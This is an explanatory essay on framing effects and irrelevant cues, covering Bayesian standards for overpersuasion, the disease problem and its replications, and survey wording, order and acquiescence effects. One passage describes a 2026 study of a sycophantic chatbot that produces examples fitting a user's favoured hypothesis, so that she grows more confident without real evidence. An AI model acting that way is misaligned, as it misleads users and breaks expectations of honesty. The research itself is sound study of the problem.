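# How irrelevant cues in wording, context and framing shift opinions, and what this means for persuasion by AI

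## What is an irrelevant cue, and when has it moved someone too far?

A tub of yoghurt can be labelled "97% fat-free" or "3% fat". The two labels state the same fact, yet people often judge a thing differently depending on which of two such descriptions they see. Social scientists call these differences framing effects and have studied them for more than half a century. In the best-known experiment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, the majority choice between two programmes against a disease reversed when the wording counted deaths instead of lives saved. AI systems now argue with people, summarise for them and write with them, so researchers have recently begun to ask whether the same cues shift opinions in those settings.

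An irrelevant cue is a feature of a message or its setting that gives no reason for or against the claim at issue. Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the claim. A leaflet's typeface is irrelevant to whether a vaccine works, but it is some evidence of the printer's skill. A speaker's standing is harder to classify, because an expert's word is some evidence on her own subject but may be none on another.

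Wording can shift opinion in two different ways. The political scientist Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, complained that scholars confuse them. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in logically equivalent words, such as "90% of patients survive" and "10% die", or "95% employment" and "5% unemployment". Most political issues involve numbers, so a speaker can frame nearly any of them this way, as *Equivalence and emphasis frames* points out. Emphasis framing stresses one true consideration over others, which changes the content as well as the wording. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally that one speaker presents as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety. A listener who turns against the rally after hearing about safety may simply have decided that safety matters more. That shift alone doesn't show that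 an irrelevant cue moved them, so equivalence framing is the cleaner test.

Overpersuasion here means a change of opinion larger than the reasons and evidence received would justify. The word is not an established technical term. Dictionary.com dates the verb *overpersuade* to 1615–25 and defines it as persuading people against their own inclination. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, a judgment of a California appeal court, Fleming (1966) described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", and gave overpersuasion as another name for it. By his own account, the schoolteacher in the case had just been through arrest and questioning and had not slept for forty hours when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment and pressed him to resign on the spot. The legal sense concerns pressure, and the teacher need not have changed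 his mind about anything when he signed. In the sense used here, a shopper in her own kitchen, under no pressure, can be overpersuaded if an appealing label changes her opinion more than the evidence justifies. Whether the persuader's conduct amounts to manipulation (influence that works by exploiting a person's biases or misrepresenting information, and not by giving reasons) is a separate matter.

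### Measuring "too far"

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, supplies the standard. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% has odds of 1 and a belief of 75% has odds of 3. In the odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives along with a version in logarithms, the rule is:

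posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds. A truly irrelevant cue is equally likely to appear in either case, so its ratio is 1 and the odds should not change.

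In an invented example, a reader thinks it 50% likely that a new bus lane will shorten journeys across her town. She reads an article whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise her odds from 1 to 1.5 and her belief to 60% (1.5 divided by 2.5). The article also has an elegant typeface, and she ends at 70%. Her odds are now 2.33 (70 divided by 30), as if the evidence had a likelihood ratio about 1.56 times its true value. If the typeface accounts for the whole difference, she has treated it as evidence with a ratio of about 1.56 when its true ratio is 1.

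The same mistake looks smaller in percentage points when the starting opinion is firmer. If she had started at 90%, the evidence would have justified about 93%, and the same surplus factor would have taken her to about 95.5%. The excess would be a little over two points instead of ten, even though she misjudged the typeface just as badly.

An overshoot does not by itself convict a cue, because people also misjudge plain evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, used the logarithmic version of the rule with a weight added:

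log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio

The reader in the example has a weight w of about 2.1, where 1 is correct updating. Augenblick and colleagues told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability, and how many diamonds and spades each deck held. Each person then saw a card from the chosen deck and stated the chance that it came from each deck. The researchers had set the proportions, so they knew the right answer every time. When the card was weak evidence, with a ratio below 1.5, people moved too far, and with the very weakest cards they behaved as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was. When the ratio was above 2, they moved too little. Between 1.5 and 2 there was no clear error in either direction. The curve fitted to the answers implies that a person starting at 50% would move to about 61% after seeing evidence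 with a ratio of 1.5, so a reader who moves to 70% has gone well beyond what ordinary misjudgement of evidence would produce on average.

In the same experiment, some participants saw a card from decks with equal shares of diamonds and spades. The card was worthless as evidence, and 96% of the answers stayed at exactly 50%. People can ignore a worthless signal when it is obviously worthless, but the irrelevance of a typeface or a turn of phrase is not obvious in the same way.

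Since multiplication gives the same product in any order, the order in which a person sees the same evidence should not affect her final belief. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this property, called path independence, as part of its benchmark for people who give several kinds of task to one AI system. Its participants fell short of the benchmark because they carried beliefs about the system from one task to the next, where rational agents would have started afresh.

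The standard can miss problems with how the evidence reached the reader. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot which hypothesis she favours. The chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its users, and it generates examples that fit her hypothesis instead of a fair sample. She treats each example as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule correctly, so she grows more confident even though the examples were chosen to match her own guess. The correct likelihood ratio is that of *being shown* the example, which is 1 if the chatbot would have produced a supporting example whether or not the hypothesis was true. She moved no further than she should have given what she knew, but she should not have moved at all given how the examples were generated.

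Bayes' rule also covers only claims that can be true or false. Support for a policy is a preference, so it has no likelihood ratio. The nearest equivalent is what economists call preference invariance, which requires that a person's ranking of the options not depend on arbitrary details of the description or the question. Someone who picks Policy A when asked "A or B?" and Policy B when asked "B or A?" violates invariance. This test can reveal an inconsistency, but it can't give a figure, such as 60%, for where the person should have ended up.

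### What an experiment can isolate

Outside laboratory experiments with marked decks, nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a newspaper article, so experiments on cues compare people with each other. Researchers write two versions of a message with the same substance but a different cue. They randomly assign each person to read one version, so the groups differ only in the cue and by chance. Then they compare the groups' answers.

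In another example with invented figures, suppose 60% of the people who read about "95% employment" support an economic programme, compared with 45% of those who read about "5% unemployment". If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the wording caused the 15-point gap. At least 15 people in every 100 would have answered differently if they had been assigned the other version. The true share may be higher, because people who shift in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

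This design can measure a cue's effect without anyone knowing the right answer. Two readers who start with the same odds and receive the same evidence should finish with the same odds. If one finishes at 70% and the other at 60%, their odds are 2.33 and 1.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.56 again, and the strength of the evidence cancels out.

The design cannot show which reader is wrong. If the evidence justified 60%, the reader at 70% went too far. If it justified 70%, the other reader moved too little, and if it justified 80%, both did. Druckman makes a similar point about preferences: if people favour a programme when told it gives 95% employment but oppose it when told it gives 5% unemployment, we cannot tell whether they support it. A framing experiment on its own therefore proves only that responses are inconsistent. A claim of overpersuasion also needs something like a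 known right answer or an argument that one version is the proper baseline.

A control group that receives no message, or a neutral one, shows what people would have answered anyway, and so whether one version raised support or the other lowered it. But the control group's opinion may itself be poorly founded, and many equivalence frames have no neutral wording. For example, a sentence about the labour market has to mention either employment or unemployment, unless it mentions both.

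Augenblick and colleagues found another way to test for overreaction when the correct belief is unknown, provided there is a long record of how beliefs changed. A person who updates correctly changes her mind only because she is learning something, so the sum of her squared changes in belief must, on average, equal the fall in her uncertainty (measured as the probability times one minus the probability). If a belief goes straight from 50% to certainty, its squared change is 0.25 and uncertainty falls by 0.25. If it goes from 50% to 70% and back before reaching certainty, the squared changes add up to 0.33, but uncertainty still falls by 0.25. One such path is weak evidence because the equality holds only on average, but excess movement across thousands of cases is a sign of overreaction. The economists applied the test to more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting exchange and to options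 on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and tended to move too little close to the end. Market prices are only a proxy for anyone's beliefs, however, and the test cannot identify which cue caused the excess movement.

Reports of cue experiments use statistical terms such as percentage points and Cohen's d. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, or between two positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points, but it is also a 25% increase. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which measures how much individuals vary. If two groups average 55 and 50 and have a standard deviation of 25, d is 0.2, which most researchers would call small. Researchers can use d to compare studies that used different scales.

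Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, which stops them from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards. Augenblick and colleagues, for instance, committed in advance to dropping anyone who failed an attention check, so they analysed 500 of the 552 people who finished. Publication bias is the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than studies that do not, so averaging only the published studies exaggerates the effect. Selective citation misleads readers in a similar way. Druckman observed in 2001 that political scientists wrote as if equivalence framing worked everywhere and cited virtually no cases where it had failed, although psychologists had published some.

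### Answers, beliefs and actions

Most of these experiments record answers to a questionnaire. A changed answer may reflect a changed belief, but the person may also have read the second wording as a different question, or had no opinion until asked and made one up from whatever came to mind. Someone who holds a belief will also answer related questions in line with it, still hold it a week later, and bet money on it. This is one reason economists pay participants for accuracy. In the card experiment, a few participants chosen at random received a bonus of either $100 or $10, and better estimates raised their chance of getting $100.

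People can change their beliefs without changing their actions, or the reverse. Many people come to believe that they should exercise more and then do not, while the teacher in Fleming's case acted without being convinced. A study that finds a five-point shift in stated support for a policy therefore does not show whether votes would change.

Before counting a framing result as consequential overpersuasion, we have to settle two questions. The first is whether the cue is really irrelevant. A speaker's choice between equivalent wordings may give the listener information. Researchers call this information leakage, and other cues can be informative too. Druckman put party names on two rival programmes in an experiment, but declined to class the names as arbitrary because they may give voters relevant information about each programme. Even a weakly informative cue justifies some of the shift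 in opinion. If elegant typefaces were 1.2 times as common on sound articles as on unsound ones, the reader in the bus-lane example would have been justified in being 64% confident, and her surplus would fall from a factor of 1.56 to 1.3.

The other question is whether the shift matters outside the study. A participant typically reads one version of a message, about a problem she may never have encountered before, and answers a few minutes later without hearing an opponent's wording. With real issues, people hear competing descriptions and have existing loyalties. There is less evidence on this than the subject's fame suggests. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman note in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* that political scientists have written a great deal about framing, but almost none of that work tests equivalent wordings of actual problems.

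## How much do choices change when the same facts are worded differently?

Researchers have tested the disease problem more often than any other framing task, so it gives the best measure of how far wording alone can shift a choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave it to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, who filled in short questionnaires in class. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, with an expected toll of 600 deaths, and to choose between two programmes against it. The 152 students in the first group read these options:

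- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a one-in-three chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-in-three chance that nobody will.

A second group read the same story with these options:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will.

In the first group, 72% chose Program A. In the second, 22% chose Program C and 78% chose Program D. A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble. Support for the certain programme was therefore 50 percentage points lower when its outcome was described in deaths rather than lives saved.

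The certain programme and the gamble also have the same expected outcome, which is each possible number of survivors multiplied by its probability and then added up:

A: 1 × 200 = 200 survivors

B: (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200 survivors

C: 1 × 400 = 400 deaths

D: (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400 deaths

With 600 people at risk, 400 expected deaths leave 200 expected survivors, so all four options have the same expected outcome. A health minister might still prefer A to B because she cannot accept any chance of losing everyone, and Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that standard decision theory allows this preference. But preference invariance requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well.

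If no students would have switched against the overall trend, 22% would have chosen the certain programme under either wording, 28% would have gambled under either, and the wording would have changed the choice of the remaining 50%.

A framing effect can occur even when the majority chooses the same option under both wordings. In an example invented by Kühberger, 10 out of 30 people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as gains, and 3 out of 30 choose it when they are described as losses. Most people gamble in both groups, but the difference between 33% and 10% is still due to the wording. The 1981 problem became famous partly because the majority choice reversed, but the size of the difference is the measure we can compare across studies.

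### Risky choices, single attributes and goals

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between options that differ in risk and the outcomes are worded as gains or as losses. Kühberger follows a 1998 typology that has two other kinds of equivalence framing. Attribute framing describes one quality of a thing in positive or negative terms, as the two yoghurt labels do. Goal framing recommends an action by stating either what a person gains from taking it or what she loses from not taking it.

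In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) tested all three kinds of framing on 500 male undergraduates, each of whom answered one question on a six-point scale. For attribute framing, students rated a drug after reading either that 70 of 100 patients had improved or that 30 had not. The average rating was 4.36 with the first wording and 3.26 with the second (d = 0.64). For goal framing, students imagined a doctor telling them either that giving up bacon would lower their cholesterol and their risk of heart disease, or that continuing to eat it would raise both. The second wording made them somewhat more inclined to stop (d = 0.40). The effect in a hospital version of the disease problem was d = 0.52. Each group had only about 50 students, which is too few to rank the three kinds by strength.

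The two bacon messages are not strictly equivalent either. If a man's cholesterol would stay level if he kept eating bacon and fall if he stopped, the first message would be true and the second false. Goal-framed messages often differ in meaning like this, which makes goal framing similar to emphasis framing.

Larger bodies of evidence show more clearly how the kinds of framing differ. Kühberger finds strong and consistent evidence for risky-choice framing, but not for goal framing. In pooled studies of persuasive messages, including health campaigns, the effect of goal framing was only about d = 0.10. For attribute framing, he knows of no meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that covers the whole field. A meta-analysis of 25 food studies found that a favourable description greatly improved people's attitudes (d = 0.82) but barely changed what they intended to do (d = 0.05).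 Some evidence also suggests that the effect shrinks or disappears once people have tried the product.

The typology may separate risky-choice framing from attribute framing too sharply. When Kühberger and a colleague asked people to judge each option of a framing problem on its own, the wording changed their opinion of the certain option but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble. The disease problem could therefore be a special case of attribute framing, in which the wording gives the certain programme a good or bad label.

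### Wording set against evidence

An experiment that varies both the evidence and the wording is more informative because it lets us compare their effects. Barnes, Tobin and colleagues (2016), in *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, did this with replication rates, the percentage of later studies that successfully repeated a finding. They gave students unfamiliar scientific claims, some with a replication rate. One group read the percentage of attempts that had succeeded, and the other read the percentage that had failed. The researchers then compared each answer with the average opinion of the same claim presented without a replication rate.

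Opinion of a claim rose steadily with its replication rate in both groups, but it was much lower when the wording counted failures instead of successes. In the first experiment, with 172 students, a success rate above about 31% made a claim more attractive than it had been on its own. When the wording counted failures, the success rate had to exceed about 79%. The negative wording therefore lowered support for a claim about as much as a 48-point drop in its replication rate would have. Barnes and colleagues repeated the study with 188 American adults aged 25 and over, and the two thresholds were about 52% and 96%.

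Barnes and colleagues had no benchmark for how much a replication rate should change a person's attitude. But their figures show the effects of the wording and the evidence on the same scale, and on that scale the wording had a substantial effect.

In one experiment, 662 students chose between two invented drugs for high blood pressure. They read that one researcher had found Ansulfazor slightly more effective than Trocamazor, with somewhat more side effects, while another had found Trocamazor much more effective. Only 10% of students chose Ansulfazor when told that 81% of attempts to replicate the second finding had succeeded, compared with 51% when told that 19% had failed.

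Confusion may explain part of the 41-point gap. Among students who read about successes, the share choosing Ansulfazor fell from 38% to 7% as the replication rate rose from 8% to 92%, as it should. Among those who read about failures, the share stayed between 46% and 58% at every rate, with no sensible pattern. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the negative sentence may have been so confusing that people picked a drug at random, and 51% is about what random choice would produce. Choices made out of confusion would not show that the wording had persuaded anyone. Confusion doesn't explain the earlier experiments well, though, because students who read about failures in those experiments responded to the replication rate about as strongly as those who read about successes.

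### The size of the effect across studies

The estimated effect of risky-choice framing has grown over time, which is unusual. In 1998, Kühberger pooled more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. Twenty years later, he and Steiger repeated and extended the analysis with a correction for publication bias. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, but this one raised it to 0.52. Kühberger takes the rise to mean that framing research has no publication bias.

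That conclusion may be stronger than the method allows. Van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2016), in *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values*, examined two popular corrections, p-curve and p-uniform, which estimate an effect from the statistically significant results alone. Both overestimate the average effect when the true effect varies a lot between studies, because studies with strong effects are the most likely to reach significance. In the 2018 analysis, the framing effect ranged from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91, depending on how researchers had set up the task. If that analysis used a correction of this type, its estimate of 0.52 is closer to the effect on tasks where framing works well than to the effect on the average task.

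Experiments on a related topic, moral judgments, do show evidence of publication bias. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of d = 0.50 when different people read the different wordings. Correcting for publication bias made the effect smaller.

Researchers can avoid the problem altogether if many laboratories run the same experiment and report every result. The Many Labs project did this, and Klein, Ratliff and colleagues published the results in 2014 as *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They chose 13 psychological effects, preregistered their main analyses, and had 36 groups of participants, 6,344 people in all, work through the same materials in a web browser, some in a laboratory and others online. Twenty-five of the groups were American and eleven came from other countries. Klein and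 colleagues kept the disease problem in its original form, except that they dropped the word "Asian" and named the participants' own country instead of the United States.

The framing effect was clear (d = 0.60, 99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67). It was statistically significant in 86% of the groups and never significant in the opposite direction. Results varied between groups no more than expected by chance, and it made no difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, in the United States or abroad.

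But 0.60 is about half of the original effect, which Klein and colleagues put at 1.13. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since even the lower end of the original's 95% confidence interval was 0.89. The participants and the setting had changed, and experiments tend to become famous partly because their results were unusually large. The 0.60 figure is the better guide for predicting what a new group of people will do.

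Researchers later posed the problem to people living through the COVID-19 pandemic. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found an effect of d = 0.69. Im and Chen's *To save or lose?* (2022) covered 102,830 people in 49 countries, and the effect appeared in every country. The estimate was h = 0.61, where h measures the gap between two percentages on a scale similar to that of d.

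Both analyses used the COVIDiSTRESS survey, which recruited people through social media in the spring of 2020, so they are not independent confirmations. The survey collected 173,426 responses and the two samples add up to 191,011, so at least 17,000 people must be in both, and the real overlap is probably much larger. They are best counted as one very large replication that two teams analysed with different rules for excluding participants. That replication is independent of Many Labs and found an effect in the same direction.

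### What an effect of 0.60 means in people

Kühberger converts d into percentages by first turning it into a correlation, r, and then placing half of r on either side of an even split:

r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.60 / √4.36 ≈ 0.29

Half of 0.29 is a little over 14 points, so about 64% of people would choose the certain programme when the outcomes are worded as lives saved, and about 36% when they are worded as deaths. If we again assume that choices centre on an even split, the pandemic results come to roughly 65% and 35% on either team's measure. The table compares these conversions with two sets of percentages that researchers observed directly.

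| Evidence | Chose the certain option, "saved" wording | Chose the certain option, "die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| More than 40 similar studies, pooled in 1999 (Kühberger) | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Klein and colleagues (converted) | about 64% | about 36% | 28 |
| Rachev and colleagues (converted) | about 65% | about 35% | 30 |

Excluding the original study, the gap is between 22 and 30 points. With a gap of 28 points, at least 28 people in every 100 would have chosen differently under the other wording, and up to 72 would have chosen the same programme either way.

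One reason for caution about those 28 is that Tversky and Kahneman did not let anyone answer that the two programmes were equally good, nor have most later researchers. A person who saw that the expected outcomes were equal, and didn't care about the risk, still had to choose one, so a slight influence from the wording was enough to decide which. The same wording might have no effect on someone with a settled preference, or on anyone if one programme were clearly better.

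### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The size of the stakes matters less than one might expect. DeKay and colleagues ran experiments that varied the stakes a hundredfold and replaced human lives with money, animals or crops. The gap between wordings averaged about 26 points and held up under nearly all these changes.

Skill with numbers offers little protection against framing effects, according to Kühberger's review. The evidence on thinking styles, such as a taste for careful reasoning, is inconsistent, and any effect of age is small. The conditions in which people decide may matter more than their traits. Some studies have found larger framing effects under time pressure and smaller ones when researchers made participants deliberate.

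Rachev and colleagues predicted that anxiety would strengthen the framing effect, and people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus did respond slightly more to the wording. The framing effect was 1.24 in log odds, and each additional standard deviation of stress went with an increase of only 0.03. Even if stress caused that increase, it would have had to rise by about five standard deviations to account for the difference between the Many Labs result of 0.60 and the pandemic result of 0.69. The American participants were only about a fifth of a standard deviation more stressed than a comparison group from 2009.

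The effect varied substantially between countries in the pandemic survey. *To save or lose?* links some of this variation to collectivism, as the effect was somewhat smaller in more collectivist societies. This doesn't necessarily contradict Many Labs, where most of the groups were American and many had only about 100 people, too few to reveal moderate differences. People who recognised the problem from earlier research also responded less to the wording. People's response to the wording was unrelated to how well they said they were following the advice on preventing infection.

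Giving numbers as counts instead of percentages weakens the effect of wording only in some cases. When Barnes and colleagues told students that 4 of 10 studies had succeeded, or that 6 of 10 had failed, the wording affected attitudes less than it had with percentages. Counts did not help in the choice between the two drugs. With 4 successes in 10, 18% chose Ansulfazor under the positive wording and 64% under the negative.

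The most complete remedy in Kühberger's review is to state both outcomes. Druckman described the programme with the certain outcome as one in which 200 people will be saved and 400 will die, and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger notes that this description contains both words ("saved" and "die") and both numbers, so we cannot tell which removed the effect. Druckman's participants also got both outcomes in one sentence, whereas someone who hears "200 saved" from one speaker and "400 dead" from another, perhaps days apart, would have to combine them herself.

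## How far do survey answers depend on the wording and order of the questions?

Pollsters were comparing wordings decades before Tversky and Kahneman wrote the disease problem, mostly on real political issues. They usually run split-sample experiments, which randomly assign survey respondents to different wordings. Donald Rugg (1941) reported an early example in *Experiments in Wording Questions*. Half of an American sample was asked "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?", and 62% said no. The other half was asked the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow", and 46% said yes. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% would not allow the speeches but 54% would forbid them, a gap of 21 percentage points.

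Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s for their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become much more tolerant of such speeches by then, but the gap between the two wordings was still roughly 20 points. The gap was smaller on some other topics, such as cigarette advertising.

The two questions may differ in meaning in ordinary speech, even though a government that does not allow something forbids it. "Forbid" suggests passing a law, and "allow" can suggest approval. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, found that people without a strong view tend to say no to both, because they don't want to take either step. Rugg's figures are consistent with this. In his survey 46% said yes to forbidding, 21% said yes to allowing and about 16% had no opinion. If nobody would have said yes to both, the remaining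 17% or so would have said no to whichever question they heard.

People in that 17% may not have changed their minds. *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Bregje Holleman, 1999) similarly concludes that both questions measure the same attitude, but that "yes, forbid" is a more extreme answer than "no, don't allow". If so, the experiment is poor evidence of overpersuasion and better evidence that a pollster can't read the level of support for a ban from either question alone.

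### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The best-known wording gap in American polling concerns money for the poor. The General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults run by NORC at the University of Chicago, has asked about government spending since 1973 (Smith and Son, 2019, *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*). The interviewer names a series of problems and asks of each, "are we spending too much, too little, or about the right amount" (quoted in Smith). For one item, some people hear "welfare" and others hear "assistance to the poor".

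AP-NORC (2020), a polling partnership between NORC and the Associated Press, published the results of both versions from the 2014 survey:

| Answer | "Assistance to the poor" | "Welfare" |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | 62% | 19% |
| About right | 24% | 29% |
| Too much | 12% | 49% |

The gap in the share answering "too little" is 43 points, larger than the gap in any modern replication of the disease problem. NORC still uses both versions, with "welfare" in *GSS 2024 Ballot 1* (2024) and "assistance to the poor" in *GSS 2024 Ballot 3* (2024). Newer polls that used only sympathetic wording give results close to those of 2014. In January 2025, about six in ten Americans said that the government spent too little on assistance to the poor, according to PBS's *Where U.S. adults think the government is spending too much*. That September, AP-NORC (2025) found that 54% thought it was doing too little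 for people in need and 22% too much. Neither poll had a "welfare" version, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

A third wording, "caring for the poor", also drew strong support. In 1984, 69% of those who chose an answer said "too little", according to *natfarez*, an entry in a codebook for the survey. The counts were 328 for "too little", 110 for "about right" and 35 for "too much".

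"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not refer to the same thing. Huber and Paris (2013), in *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption in Question Wording Experiments*, asked Americans which programmes each term covered and got different lists. A person who wants more money for food banks and less for cash benefits can say that the country spends too little on assistance to the poor and too much on welfare without contradicting herself. Tom Smith of NORC argued in 1987 that "welfare" brings waste and bureaucracy to mind in a way that "poor" does not. Several other pairs of wordings in the survey have the same weakness. For example, "halting the rising crime rate" is a goal that few people oppose, whereas "law enforcement" is one means of achieving it.

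One way to test this explanation is to keep the recipients fixed and change only the word. The polling company YouGov did so in June 2024 with 1,110 adult citizens. The questionnaire in *Government Welfare* (2024) asked whether each of several groups was getting too much, too little or the right amount of government "welfare". For a random half of the sample, the word was "assistance" instead. YouGov's *Majorities of Republicans say immigrants and refugees receive too much government welfare* reports that the wording made no significant difference. With roughly 555 people in each half, chance could have hidden a difference of up to about seven points, but not one of 43 points.

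The recipients mattered far more. Only 11% thought that poor people received too much, compared with 45% for immigrants. YouGov's question differs from NORC's because it is about the amount each group gets, not national spending, and its list of 25 groups may make people think harder about who needs help. Even so, the result suggests that much of the 43-point gap comes from what people imagine when they hear "welfare" with no recipient named. An opinion about different people or programmes is a different opinion, so not all of the gap can count as an effect of wording on a single opinion.

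### When an earlier question changes a later answer

Order effects partly avoid this difficulty, because every respondent hears the same words. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley tested one pair of questions in 1948, early in the Cold War, and described the experiment in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (1950). One question was whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. The other was whether a Communist country like Russia should do the same for American reporters. Half the sample heard the questions in one order and half in the other. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

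| Question | Year | When it came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit Communist reporters | 1948 | 36% | 73% |
| Admit Communist reporters | 1980 | 55% | 75% |
| Admit American reporters | 1948 | 90% | 66% |
| Admit American reporters | 1980 | 82% | 64% |

In 1948, twice as many people supported admitting Communist reporters to the United States when they were first asked whether Russia should admit American ones. The usual explanation is reciprocity. People find it awkward to demand access for their own country's reporters while refusing it to the other side's, so they tend to match their second answer to their first. But not everyone did. Among people who heard the American question first, 90% wanted access for American reporters and 73% would grant it to Communist ones, so at least 17% applied a double standard.

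The first question reminds people of fairness, which is a reason to admit Communist reporters, though it contains no evidence about the reporters themselves. The order therefore works more like emphasis framing than like an irrelevant cue. Arguably, the second answers are even the better ones, since people gave them with both cases in mind. But a shift of this size shows that not every answer reports a fixed opinion that the pollster merely collects.

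Psychologists call an order effect *assimilation* when the answer to a later question moves towards the answer to an earlier one, or towards what the earlier question brought to mind, and *contrast* when it moves away. David Moore's *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (2002) gives an example of each from Gallup polls in the 1990s. Gallup asked Americans whether various politicians were honest and trustworthy. When each man came first, 50% said yes for President Bill Clinton and 68% for his vice-president, Al Gore. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the ratings moved towards each other and the gap shrank from 18 points to three. The ratings of two Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, moved apart. Gingrich had 41% and Dole 60% when each came first, but 33% and 64% when each came second, so the gap grew from 19 points to 31.

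Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed a rule for predicting whether earlier material shifts a judgment toward it (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). People form a temporary picture of whatever they are judging. They assimilate if they include the earlier material in that picture, and contrast if they leave it out and use it as a standard of comparison. They are more likely to include it when judging a broad category. In one of the experiments, thinking about politicians involved in a scandal lowered people's trust in politicians in general, because the category includes the politicians in the scandal, but raised their trust in specific other politicians, who looked honest by comparison.

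People also exclude material when they think they have already reported it. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, asked about satisfaction with marriage and with life as a whole. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when the question about marriage did, because the marriage was then fresh in people's minds. But when an introduction announced both questions together, the correlation was only 0.18. People apparently took the second question to mean the rest of their lives, since they had just described their marriages. They had changed their interpretation of the question, which is a reasonable thing to do in conversation. (They can also draw inferences from the range of answers on offer.)

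The rule is of limited use for forecasting, because a pollster could have made a decent case in advance for an effect in either direction. Clinton and Gore were running mates, which may have encouraged people to group them together, but Gingrich and Dole were also leaders of the same party.

### Agreeing with whatever the question states

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "agree", "true" or "yes" whatever the statement is. To measure it, researchers give half of a sample a statement and the other half its negation, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". Without acquiescence, the share who call the first statement true should equal the share who call the second one false. If the first share is larger, people have acquiesced. These pairs are a stricter test of equivalence than "forbid" and "allow", because exactly one of the two statements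 must be true.

Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, can't explain Rugg's result. It would have raised the share who would forbid the speeches and lowered the share who would not allow them, but Rugg found that fewer people would forbid the speeches than would not allow them. If his respondents did tend to say yes, this made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been.

In six surveys in the United States and China, Hill and Roberts (2025) tested opposite versions of 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. On all but one, more people appeared to believe the original claim when asked whether they agreed with it than when asked about its opposite. For example, 53% agreed that Trump had refused, in the third presidential debate of 2016, to say whether he would concede if he lost. When the statement said the opposite, only 32% rejected it. On a question about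 the FBI director telling Congress of newly found Clinton emails, the figures were 64% and 22%. Hill and Roberts later had to correct one part of the surveys.

If acquiescence pushes the results of the two versions equally far in opposite directions, the true figure lies halfway between them, and a normal poll exaggerates by only half the gap. Belief in the debate claim would then be 42.5%, and the original wording would have exaggerated it by 10.5 points.

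Much of the average gap depended on who was answering. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a later replication, used both the online platform that had supplied one of the American samples and a panel with better-quality respondents. The average gap between versions was 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 points among 2,193 new respondents from the same platform, and 4.9 points among 3,036 people on the better panel. If both versions push answers equally, an ordinary "true or false" question exaggerates agreement by about two and a half points among reasonably careful respondents, and by six or seven on the weaker platform.

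The survey company had coded 14 people with no recorded education as −3105, and a statistical model treated that code as a real value. After the correction removed those 14 people, acquiescence appeared to be strongest among people with postgraduate degrees. This was an early sign of a problem with the data, because decades of research had found the most educated people to be the least prone to acquiescence. The replication found the same pattern on the original platform but not on the better panel. Most likely, some inattentive or dishonest respondents claimed degrees they did not have and clicked "true". Attention checks did not remove the pattern entirely.

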